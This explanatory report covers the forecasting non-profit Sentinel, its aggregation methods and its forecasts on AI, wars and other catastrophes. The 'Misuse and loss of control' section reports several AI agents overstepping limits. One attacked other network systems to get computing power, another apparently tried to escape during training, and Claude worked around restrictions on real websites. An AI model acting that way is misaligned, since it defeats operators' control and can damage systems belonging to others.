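# Sentinel's forecasts on AI developments and global catastrophes

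## What Sentinel is and how it produces a probability

Sentinel is a small American non-profit that monitors the news for early signs of global catastrophes and estimates the probability of what may follow. Nuño Sempere, a programmer and forecaster, started it in 2024. Rai Sur, who had earlier co-founded a cryptocurrency company, joined as cofounder within months. Sentinel's main product is a free weekly newsletter, the "Global Risks Weekly Roundup", which covers wars, epidemics, AI and the economy. Issues are numbered by week and year, so #16/2026 dates from April 2026. Most of Sentinel's forecasters come from Samotsvety, a group that Sempere co-founded and that became known through forecasting tournaments. They practise judgmental forecasting, which means they read, argue and then state a probability, using past frequencies where these exist and otherwise relying on their own judgment.

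### Origins and purpose

Sempere first looked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. He described the plan in *ALERT* (Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team). Forecasters would watch continuously for trouble, and capable people with few other commitments could gather when it came. A $10,000 grant through Manifund in March 2024 paid for a proof of concept. In July, a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $85,000.

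The fullest case for the organisation is in Munn, rai and NunoSempere (2024), *Sentinel Funding Memo*, which the founders, Sempere (NunoSempere online) and Sur (rai), wrote and Saul Munn posted for them that November. They argue that much of the work against large catastrophes relies on a view of the world that takes years to test, so an error in that view can waste the whole effort before anyone notices. The worst events also tend to be ones that nobody had listed. Good forecasters do well over months. They conclude that some dangers will become visible only weeks or months ahead, and that much of the chance to reduce the harm comes then, when the details are known. In *Fund Sentinel for Q4 2024*, a pitch to donors the same autumn, Sempere called this the biggest philosophical difference between Sentinel and other projects in effective altruism, which he thinks start from a fixed idea of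 the threat and reason down from it.

Linch Zhang's *Early-warning Forecasting Center* had earlier proposed a standing body of forecasters, whose most important use would be to provide extra warning time in a crisis. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and the argument is weaker on that point.

Sentinel originally planned to act on its forecasts through an emergency response team. When the forecasters raised the alarm, volunteers with mixed skills would alert people in a position to act, put up websites and gather data. The team was modelled on VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that found Covid vaccine doses by phoning pharmacies and did this better than the official systems. By August 2024 the team had ten members. Donors were less sure about the response team than about the forecasting. Jaime Sevilla, who praised the newsletter on the Manifund page, was "more cautious about the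 rapid response angle", and the founders acknowledged early sceptics who wanted Sentinel to stick to forecasting.

Sentinel has largely moved away from emergency response, as the sceptics wanted. In *Forecasting global disasters*, an application to ACX Grants, Sempere wrote that the focus had moved to foresight and automated tools, essentially because of what funders wanted. The programme, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave $50,000. In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere reported in *Sentinel* that they had de-emphasised emergency response for lack of money, and called the way they had set up the reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They proposed an alert system that volunteers could join on their own, a paid head of response, drills and a fund for the first day of a crisis. These would cost about $425,000, none of which they had funded. In mid-2026 Sentinel still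 listed nine people in a "somewhat inactive" emergency response team, and its main website still described forecasters alerting the response team first and the public second. In practice, the weekly brief serves as the alert, and its readers decide whether to act on it.

Sentinel is now a small operation. As of November 2025 it spent about $300,000 a year, including some $85,000 on five part-time forecasters working below market rates. It had about $700,000 of the $1.6 million budget it hoped for. Besides Sempere, the forecasters included Lisa Murillo, who concentrates on biological and geopolitical risks; Vidur Kapur, who also forecasts for a hedge fund; Tolga Bilge, a policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI; and an anonymous geopolitics forecaster. The founders said about half the forecasters lean left and half lean right. The newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, 39 of them paying.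 The mid-2026 team list consists of Sempere, Kapur, Bilge, Lisa and Leif Sigrúnsson. Sentinel was then still looking for a technical hire, more forecasters and more money, which suggests that the planned expansion had not happened.

### From the news to a question

Sentinel starts a weekly brief with software that parses "millions of news items a week"; in 2024 the figure was around two million. The main program draws on Google News, GDELT (a database of world news coverage), Chinese military news, Wikipedia's current-events pages and smaller feeds such as announcements of weapons sales. NunoSempere writes in *Eye of Sauron* that the program looks for events that could kill over a million people, and their precursors. Language models filter out irrelevant items, and the program groups related reports. A person then goes through the rest in a plain text window, dismissing items singly or a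 page at a time and saving those worth discussing. Sentinel has a separate tool for Twitter accounts, and in 2025 it began to parse Reddit, where a cheap model filters posts first and a more expensive one checks what is left.

In November 2025 all this cost around $500 a month in fees for software access, so most of the reading has to be shallow. An item that the models wrongly discard reaches the forecasters only if one of them runs into it elsewhere. (They do spend time on X themselves, so this is not hopeless.)

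The forecasters discuss what survives and turn some of it into questions. A good question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. In Sentinel's brief #26/2026, *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), the forecasters estimated the probability that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would exceed half its pre-war level on 15 July. More than 60 ships went through on 24 June, well over half the pre-war level. But the rule from the week before required a seven-day average above 52 transits, so one day's traffic did not settle the question.

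Other questions are defined more loosely. In brief #16/2026, Sempere (2026) reported a 20% chance of "ongoing hostilities" between the US and Iran on 3 November 2026, but did not define hostilities. If there were a truce with occasional drone strikes, people could disagree about how the question resolves.

A question's deadline matters as much as its definitions. After the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the forecasters estimated the chance of a reversal by the end of 2027. A reader commented that the uncertainty would cause damage long before then, and that the useful timeframe was two months. Sentinel agreed, explaining that the team had been thinking about whether the courts would side with Anthropic, not how soon. Sentinel also updates its forecasts on some questions from week to week. In brief #44/2025, it put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan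 soil before December at 52%, down from 61% a week earlier.

Once the question has resolved, anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen.

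### From separate estimates to one number

Each forecaster gives a probability, and Sentinel publishes a single aggregate. The weekly briefs do not normally list the separate estimates, but a Samotsvety exercise from October 2024 does. Seven forecasters, including Sempere, Kapur and Bilge, estimated the chance that various calamities would each kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. For AI, six of them gave estimates of 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%, and the published aggregate was 9.7%.

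To get there, turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A 10% chance becomes 0.111, a 40% chance 0.667. Multiply the six odds together and take the sixth root, which gives their geometric mean:

(0.111 × 0.0101 × 0.667 × 0.190 × 0.0204 × 0.538)^(1/6) ≈ 0.108

Converting the odds back into a probability gives 0.108/1.108, or 9.7%. The geometric mean of the probabilities would have been 8.7%, and the plain average 17.3%. The arithmetic shows that the exercise used the geometric mean of the odds, as Sempere wrote in its introduction, although the label beside the AI figure reads "geometric mean of forecaster probabilities".

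A decent reason to prefer the odds is that the combined chances of yes and no then always add up to 100%. With probabilities, they can fall short. The same six people's probabilities that AI will *not* kill a million people in any of those years (90%, 99%, 60% and so on) have a geometric mean of 81.2%. Adding the 8.7% for yes gives only 89.9%.

The choice between a geometric mean and a plain average is harder, and it matters most for rare events. Three questions from the same exercise, worked each way, make the pattern plain:

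| Calamity | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of probabilities | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 22.2% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| AI | 9.7% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Alien invasion | 0.00014% | 0.00014% | 0.033% |

The method of combining forecasters' estimates hardly matters for pandemics. If one forecaster says 30%, no one else can give a probability ten times as high, so the estimates stay within a small factor of each other. Estimates near zero can differ by much larger factors. The three estimates for an alien invasion ranged from 0.00000025% to 0.1%, and their plain average is more than two hundred times the published figure.

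A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the forecaster who is most certain that nothing will happen. If the forecaster who gave 1% on AI had said 0.1%, the aggregate would have dropped from 9.7% to 6.8%, while the plain average would have moved from 17.3% to 17.2%. This weighting is fine if the forecaster knows something the others don't, but if they chose the low number carelessly, the aggregate understates the danger. In a publication about catastrophes, understating a danger is worse than overstating it.

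The 9.7% figure also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Two of the six gave 2% or less and two gave 35% or more, but six forecasts of 10% would have produced almost the same figure. The forecasters' comments partly explain the spread. One gave a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and 20% if it does not, which works out to 40% overall. Another wavered between 0.2% and 20% and joked about taking a geometric average of their own moods, which would be 2%. The first forecaster was counting wars fought with AI, while another was unsure whether such wars belonged under AI. Part of the spread may therefore come from different readings of the question, which averaging cannot correct.

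A single forecaster can also noticeably change the aggregate. Brief #16/2026 puts the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 1.6%, rising to 2% if enough states agree to award the presidency by national popular vote. Sempere noted that one forecaster had jumped from 2.5% to 7%. If five people answered, that jump alone would be enough to raise the aggregate from 1.6% to 2%.

### Ranges and status colours

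Sentinel follows each aggregate with a range in brackets, as in "43% (30% to 62%)". The range runs from the lowest individual estimate to the highest, so it is not a margin of error. Sentinel explained this after a reader asked in early 2026 whether the range covered the middle half of the estimates or all of them. The reader had also half-believed that "forecasters estimate" referred to figures collected from prediction markets. (In 2024 Sentinel's website did show prices from the betting sites Manifold and Polymarket for some questions.) Sentinel replied that the numbers come from its own forecasters and that the aggregate is "the geometric mean", but did not specify what it is the mean of. Sentinel was still writing "forecasters estimate" in February, but by April it had switched to the clearer "our forecasters" in its briefs.

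A range of this kind depends entirely on the lowest and highest forecasters. Brief #26/2026 gave a 14% chance (3% to 75%) that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of 2026, and one reader called the spread "utterly insane". If five forecasters answered, the middle three must have averaged around 10% to 13%, so the 75% was probably one person's view. Readers have to work this out themselves. The team occasionally explains its disagreements better, as in an episode of Sur's *The Sentinel Podcast* where the forecasters talked through a broad disagreement over regime change in Iran.

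The briefs also contain reporting errors. The Crimea figure is 14% (3% to 75%) in the summary of that brief and 15% (5% to 75%) further down. Brief #16/2026 has a more confusing error. In it, Sempere gave the forecasters' 95th percentile for damage from a cyberattack over the next year as $78 billion ($10 billion to $300 billion), "with the median at $100B". Read literally, this is impossible, because a median cannot be higher than the 95th percentile. The same brief gives only a 14% chance of damage above $15 billion, which puts the median below $15 billion.

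The two figures are probably the geometric mean ($78 billion) and the median ($100 billion) of the forecasters' individual estimates of the 95th percentile. For example, five hypothetical estimates of $10, $80, $100, $120 and $300 billion would give both figures. Both could therefore be correct, but a reader who took "median" to mean the median of the forecast itself would think a $100 billion attack was as likely as not.

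Sentinel's last step in producing a brief is to put a colour in the title for the state of the world that week. In the spring and summer of 2026 the colour was green or yellow; in 2024 Sentinel had used a written label, "Risk: Low". When readers asked what the colours mean, Sentinel answered that they are "a bit undefined", adding that yellow made sense in a week that called for more alertness and that it mattered whether trouble stayed within the Middle East. Brief #16/2026 was yellow, in a week when the US was blockading Iranian ports. Sentinel (2026) was back to green by late May. Brief #26/2026 was also green, in a week when the US and Iran exchanged strikes and the death toll from Ebola rose from 256 to 360.

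## Forecasts on AI developments

Samotsvety gave a 9.7% chance of mass deaths from AI within ten years, a forecast that can't be checked soon. The weekly briefs contain narrower AI questions, with deadlines months or a few years away. Most of the questions asked in 2026 have deadlines at the end of that year or later, so only a few have resolved as of early December.

### Capabilities and releases

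METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. This is the model's 50% time horizon. On 9 February 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 7.6% chance (3% to 20%) that METR would estimate a time horizon of 100 hours or more for some model by the end of the year. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, mentioned two ways this could happen: time horizons might grow faster once models can work for a full day, or developers might improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of its work.

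Two weeks later the brief reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had a time horizon of 14.5 hours. From there, the horizon would have to double about every 3.7 months to reach 100 hours by 31 December. METR called its measurement extremely noisy, because models could already do nearly all of its test tasks. A model might therefore handle 100-hour tasks without METR being able to show it.

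The forecasters were more confident about mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a collection of unsolved problems and grades them by how much a solution would matter, from "moderately interesting" through "solid result" and "major advance" to "breakthrough". In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI to solve a problem in the collection, one graded "moderately interesting". The forecasters then gave a 67% chance (55% to 85%) that AI would solve a "solid result" problem by the end of 2026.

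That forecast now looks too low. By late May, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The forecast still depends on Epoch's list, so solving a famous problem that is not on the list does not count.

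Several forecasts concern Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to large technology and security firms. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems, and considered it too dangerous for general release. On 27 April the forecasters gave a 73% chance, with individual forecasts from 51% to 90%, that before 2027 Anthropic would publicly release a model that outperformed Mythos Preview on more than half of the "agentic" and "coding" benchmarks examined. Anthropic had shown that it could build such a model, so the main doubt was whether it would release one to the public.

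A public model, Claude Fable 5.2, almost certainly beats the April preview of Mythos on most coding tests, because it is built on Mythos's successor. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic announced the two as versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations, while Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

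The forecasters also estimated when an open-source model would match Mythos. Their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. That lag would put open-weight models in mid-October about level on cyber with the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos, so the December date may turn out very close.

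It is hard to decide what counts as a match because the brief referred to "Mythos-level capabilities" without naming a test. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed cyberattack material from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). An open model could equal Mythos in general ability and still be worse at hacking, the skill that made Mythos alarming.

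In February, the forecasters gave a 12% chance (10% to 18%) that a Chinese model would enter the top three of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by the end of 2026. A Chinese start-up had just released a model trained entirely on Huawei chips. A week later the brief cautioned that Chinese companies choose benchmarks on which their models nearly match the best and train for those benchmarks, so the models look closer to the frontier than they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. Several American companies release models every few months, so that gap probably keeps it out of the top three.

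The most far-reaching forecast is for artificial superintelligence, which Sempere defined in April 2026 as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Each forecaster gave a median year, and the median of those was 2031. The combined range ran from 2028 to 2050, and at least one forecaster's 90th percentile was "never". The brief first gave the median as 2039 and corrected it to 2031 a week later.

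The forecast also assumes no catastrophe, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, so an unconditional date would be later. The question followed an update from Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They had moved their dates earlier because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents were better than they had expected.

Some questions about AI capabilities will probably never be resolved. In March 2025, amid talk that OpenAI had lost its edge, the forecasters gave a 40% chance that it had the most capable general-purpose model internally, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Sentinel Minutes*. Outsiders can't check this forecast because companies do not publish what their unreleased models can do.

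### Misuse and loss of control

The Mythos announcement also prompted the cyberattack estimates of 20 April 2026. The main one was a 14% chance (5% to 25%) of an attack or campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. The forecasters cited the early-2000s email worms Klez, Sobig and Mydoom as precedents.

Those precedents support different base rates, depending on which years are counted. Three cases in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025 give 12% a year, so the forecasters' 14% would add very little for AI. But email was new when those cases occurred, and defences were poor. If no attack in the last twenty years has reached $15 billion, a standard rule of thumb for events with no recent cases, (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), gives about 4.5% a year. The forecasters' 14% would be roughly triple that rate.

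The $15 billion threshold is high. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month, and the government responded by underwriting a £1.5 billion loan. A specialist at the Royal United Services Institute called the attack unprecedented in Britain. The $15 billion question also did not require AI to play any part, so a yes would not by itself show that the worry about Mythos was justified. The forecasters gave a 1.6% chance of a financial shock, defined as a fall of at least 27% in the S&P 500 within ten trading days of an attack.

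Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute later found it about as good as Mythos on the institute's cyber tasks. In early May, Sentinel published a forecast giving a 7% chance (5% to 8%) that OpenAI would make the model unavailable to the public before 2027 because of its use in cyberattacks. This would require attackers to use the model, and OpenAI to find out and withdraw it rather than tighten the safeguards. Retiring GPT-5.5 in favour of a newer model would not count.

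Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it. In March 2026 the forecasters gave a 5% chance (3% to 7%) that such an incident would cause more than $100 million in damage that year. They had several recent reports as evidence. An agent at Meta had exposed sensitive data to unauthorised people. Dan Lahav, a security researcher, described an agent at a Californian company that attacked other parts of the network to get more computing power and brought down a critical system. Researchers at Alibaba had reported that their agent ROME apparently tried to break out during training. One forecaster found the ROME report plausible but wondered why companies with more powerful agents had not reported anything similar.

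Anthropic has since done so in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. This is roughly consistent with the 5% forecast, since such incidents happen but very few cause anything like $100 million in damage. A damage threshold is easy to score, but it misses a growing number of less damaging incidents, which might be a better warning.

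### Regulation in the United States

On 11 May 2026 the forecasters gave a 32% chance (27% to 40%) that the federal government would regulate the release of all new models from frontier laboratories by 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. The White House was reportedly considering an executive order that would require government review before release. Two weeks later, according to Sentinel, Trump held off on signing an order that only encouraged companies to submit their models.

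The forecast's deadline has passed, and the answer is probably no. An order that only encourages review would hardly count as regulation, and in May even that was more than the US government would accept. But the forecast should not be scored without confirmation of what the government did between June and November.

In April, the forecasters gave a 39% chance (15% to 60%) that at least two Democratic and two Republican senators would cosponsor an AI bill mentioning existential or extinction risk before 20 January 2029. They gave a 61% chance (35% to 80%) for a bill mentioning widespread job loss. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill in March that referred to existential risks, so the harder condition to meet is getting two Republican cosponsors.

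That bill would also halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed safety legislation. One forecaster said it "has less than a zero percent chance of being passed". In February, the group had estimated a 4% chance (2% to 7%) that a federal moratorium would become law before 2029. Most Democrats in Congress had not endorsed the idea, and it would need Republican votes and might face a veto. But the forecasters thought an AI accident or heavy job losses could change lawmakers' minds.

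Sentinel's forecasters expected public opinion on AI to stay about the same. They predicted that in the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 51% of Americans (47% to 56%) would be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 12% (10% to 15%) would be more excited than concerned. Both figures are close to those of earlier years.

### Agreement between the US and China

The biggest apparent change in Sentinel's AI forecasts concerns diplomacy. In September 2025 the forecasters gave a 1.3% chance (0.8% to 2%) that the US and China would agree on AI regulations by the end of 2026. In May 2026 they gave a 21% chance (15% to 35%) of a bilateral arrangement by the same date.

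Sentinel's *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025) explains the low figure. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had just told the UN Security Council that the US rejected any global governance of AI. The forecasters thought an agreement extremely unlikely without a shock on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and thought that even after one, governments would need time to draft the rules. Sentinel said it would have liked the major powers to reach an agreement.

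The May question's criteria were much easier to meet. The two governments only had to announce an arrangement that stated or clearly implied reciprocal "expectations, commitments, rules, or norms" on AI development, deployment, security or military use. A joint sentence about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons would probably be enough, though it would not count as an agreement on regulations under the September question.

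American and Chinese officials had just discussed guardrails for frontier models, and Trump had said in April that there should be government safeguards on AI. But the time left had shrunk from fifteen months to seven and a half, which on its own should have lowered the probability.

Sentinel did not repeat the September question in May, so nobody can separate the two effects exactly, but a second forecast from the same May brief helps. The forecasters gave only an 8.7% chance (5% to 15%) that the US would publicly support, before 2027, an international AI body that included China and had a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That is less than half the probability they gave, in the same week and with the same talks in mind, to a less demanding kind of cooperation, even though American support alone would be enough for the forecasted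 event to occur.

Even if the talks had tripled the chance of real regulation, from 1.3% to about 4%, the looser wording would still have to account for a further fivefold increase to reach 21%. The wording therefore probably explains most of the increase, and a reader who treated the two figures as one series would greatly overestimate how much the forecasters had changed their minds.

In February, Sempere reported a 6.6% chance (4% to 10%) that, before 2029, an IAEA-like institution including both countries would exist or a treaty would provide for one. Spread evenly over the 34 months until 2029, that is about 2% for the rest of 2026, still close to the September figure.

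The forecasters disagreed mainly about China. One argued that China was not far behind, did not trust the US to keep its word and wanted powerful AI for its own military. Another thought that China was clearly behind and so had less to lose from a deal, and pointed out that Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for global rules. If Chinese leaders believed American executives who said superintelligence could bring decisive power, they would have good reason to accept limits on both sides.

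### Companies and markets

Many of the economic forecasts are about Anthropic. On 2 March 2026, days after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, the forecasters gave a 72% chance (65% to 80%) that the designation would be reversed by the end of 2027, through a reconciliation or in court. A federal judge temporarily halted enforcement in March, but an appeals court declined to block the designation in April.

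The forecasters also estimated that, if the designation stood, Anthropic would have a 34% chance (19% to 60%) of still raising money at a higher valuation by the end of 2026 and a 24% chance (5% to 50%) of collapsing by the end of 2027. Some feared that the Pentagon would force its contractors, and their suppliers in turn, to stop using Anthropic's models.

Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, but by the end of May a new funding round had taken it past OpenAI, which had raised money at $730 billion in February. The forecasters had given this a 34% chance, and it happened within three months. Formally, the forecast counts only if the designation survives to the end of 2027, but they had clearly overestimated how much the dispute would frighten investors. Their February interval for Anthropic's value at the end of 2026 easily covers the new figure, but it ran from about zero to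 $1.8 trillion, wide enough to cover almost any outcome.

On 1 June Sentinel gave a 35% chance (20% to 51%) that Anthropic's valuation would exceed OpenAI's by at least 50% on 1 June 2027. Anthropic filed to go public in October, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). By June 2027 its shares may have a daily market price, while OpenAI's valuation may still come from a months-old funding round. How the forecast resolves could depend on how old a valuation the forecasters accept.

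The forecasters also considered how far the stock market depends on a few technology companies. In May they gave a 33% chance (15% to 60%) that Alphabet, Nvidia, Amazon, Broadcom and Apple would account for at least 65% of the S&P 500's growth in the fourth quarter of 2026. The question has no obvious answer if the index falls over the quarter.

### Outcomes so far

Three forecasts have an outcome or a deadline that has passed:

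| Question | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly releases a model that beats Mythos Preview on most agentic and coding benchmarks | 73% | End of 2026 | Almost certainly yes |
| US regulates the release of all new frontier models | 32% | 3 November 2026 | Probably no, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic raises money at a higher valuation, if its designation stands to the end of 2027 | 34% | End of 2026 | It raised the money; the condition is still open |

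These forecasts are too few to establish a consistent bias. The one forecast on the wrong side of 50% underestimated an AI company, and the mathematics forecast, though still formally open, seems to have underestimated AI itself. There is no sign yet of a similar error about governments, which have mostly not taken the actions that Sentinel considered unlikely.

The main open questions, by deadline:

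| Question | Probability | Deadline | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR assesses a model at 100 hours | 7.6% | End of 2026 | Open |
| AI solves a "solid result" problem in Epoch's collection | 67% | End of 2026 | Probably yes |
| Chinese model enters Epoch's top three | 12% | End of 2026 | Probably no |
| Loss-of-control incident costs over $100 million | 5% | End of 2026 | Open |
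| OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.5 over cyberattacks | 7% | End of 2026 | Open |
| US and China agree on AI regulations | 1.3% | End of 2026 | Open |
| US and China announce a looser AI arrangement | 21% | End of 2026 | Open |
| US supports an IAEA-like body that includes China | 8.7% | End of 2026 | Open |
| Cyberattack causes over $15 billion in damage | 14% | 20 April 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic's valuation exceeds OpenAI's by half | 35% | 1 June 2027 | Open |
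| Government or courts reverse Anthropic's designation | 72% | End of 2027 | Open |
| IAEA-like body exists or has a treaty behind it | 6.6% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Federal moratorium on data centres becomes law | 4% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Senators of both parties back a bill naming extinction risk | 39% | 20 January 2029 | Open |

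## Forecasts on wars, epidemics and other catastrophes

The October 2024 Samotsvety exercise that put the risk from AI at about 10% also covered fifteen other dangers, using the same threshold of a million deaths in a single year. The estimates for war, natural pandemics and "the unexpected" were each roughly twice the estimate for AI.

### The ten-year table

| Danger | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
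| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2% to 2% |
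| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | none given |

Further down, the same post gives 25% for war and 15% for a third world war. These figures probably differ from the table's because each list of individual estimates in that part of the post omits one forecaster. The five listed estimates for war combine to 24.7%, but none is as low as 18%, the bottom of the table's range. Adding an estimate of 18% lowers the aggregate to 23.5%. For a third world war, adding the missing estimate of 5% lowers the aggregate from 15% to 12%.

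The forecasters started from base rates where history offered them. They counted four large pandemics in the past hundred years: Covid, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 ≈ 33.5%

They ended a third lower, at 22%, mainly because medicine has improved and governments learned something from Covid. For war, the same formula gives 18%, based on two world wars in a century, and one forecaster got 21.5% from data covering 1400 to 2000. Neither the war in Ukraine, which had killed about 200,000 people in two years, nor the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 in a hundred days, would meet the million-death threshold.

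Base rates are much less reliable for rarer events. For volcanoes, Sempere first guessed that between three and ten eruptions in the past 2,000 years would each kill a million people if they happened today, which gives a 1.5% to 5% chance per decade. He then multiplied the frequency of large eruptions by the chance that one strikes near a big city with too little warning, or disrupts a whole region, and got 0.09% to 0.48%. He settled on 0.2% to 2%, which he called a judgment call.

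The probabilities can't be added up, because one event can count under several entries. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons, war and third world war. The entries sum to about 98%. Leaving out the third world war and treating the rest as independent gives about a 61% chance of at least one catastrophe. Several forecasters thought AI might cause a war, so the combined risk they had in mind was probably lower than 61%.

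"The unexpected" covers anything not on the list. If 21% is about right, a team that watches only for known dangers will miss a threat nearly as large as pandemics, which supports Sentinel's broad news searches. However, this figure is the least well supported. One forecaster suggested calculating a base rate from past surprises, but the published estimate doesn't use one.

The 21% also includes some dangers that are not very unexpected, such as famine, because the forecasters ran out of energy to estimate them separately. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. In April 2026 Sempere passed on press warnings that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could leave millions hungry by cutting fertiliser exports from the Gulf. If a million people died as a result, the forecasters would have to count this as unexpected despite the warnings.

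Sempere noticed that no danger was given a probability between 3% and 10% and wondered if this was a failure of imagination. A reply under a copy of the post, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, called the exercise "pretty casual" and said it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times the effort.

### Other estimates of the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures for AI. In May and June 2026 it surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and members of the public. In September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models.

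| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2024 | Over a million deaths in one year | 10% by late 2034 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | Death of 10% of the world's population | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| AIRO, 2026 | Death of 10% of the world's population | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
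| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 70% by 2050 |

These forecasts define catastrophe differently and cover different dates. A tenth of the world's population is over 800 million people, about 800 times Samotsvety's threshold, so 10% and 0.47% do not contradict each other. A straight line between AIRO's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 1.6% for 2034. Someone who accepted both that and Samotsvety's 10% would have to think that one in six AI disasters that kill a million people go on to kill a tenth of humanity. With the experts' figures, the share would be about one in fifteen. Both shares are believable if the main fear is an AI takeover.

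The forecasts for the lower threshold are harder to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave even odds that a harmful event of the smaller kind, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by 2035. Samotsvety's 10% would then mean that nearly a third of such events kill at least a million people, 20,000 times the number of deaths needed to qualify. So Samotsvety's forecasters were probably much more worried than the Institute's experts. Counting wars fought with AI doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Institute's respondents also had AI-assisted military systems in mind.

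Expectations about the speed of AI progress probably explain some of the difference. The same experts put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. AIRO's models also give different estimates for 2050, from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark in July 2026, but nobody can yet check how well people or models forecast catastrophes decades ahead.

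### The war with Iran

Sentinel first gave probabilities for a US strike against Iran in *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (January 2026). By 23 February, the US had about three times as many aircraft in position as it had for its June 2025 strikes. F-22 fighters had appeared in Britain, as they had a few days before those strikes, and Trump had hinted that he would decide within ten days. But negotiators in Geneva had agreed on "guiding principles", and another round of talks was due that Thursday.

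The forecasters gave a 38% chance (25% to 51%) of a US strike on Iran by 8 March, 66% (55% to 75%) by the end of March and 79% (65% to 90%) by the end of June. Five days later, on 28 February, the US and Israel bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Elimam, Abouhassira and Mills, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026).

A single event settled all three forecasts, so they amount to one success, though a good one. Persian Popoff's *Situation Report* (2026) gives Polymarket's betting prices for the day before the brief as 57% by the end of March and 67% by the end of June. Sentinel's forecasts were 9 and 12 percentage points higher.

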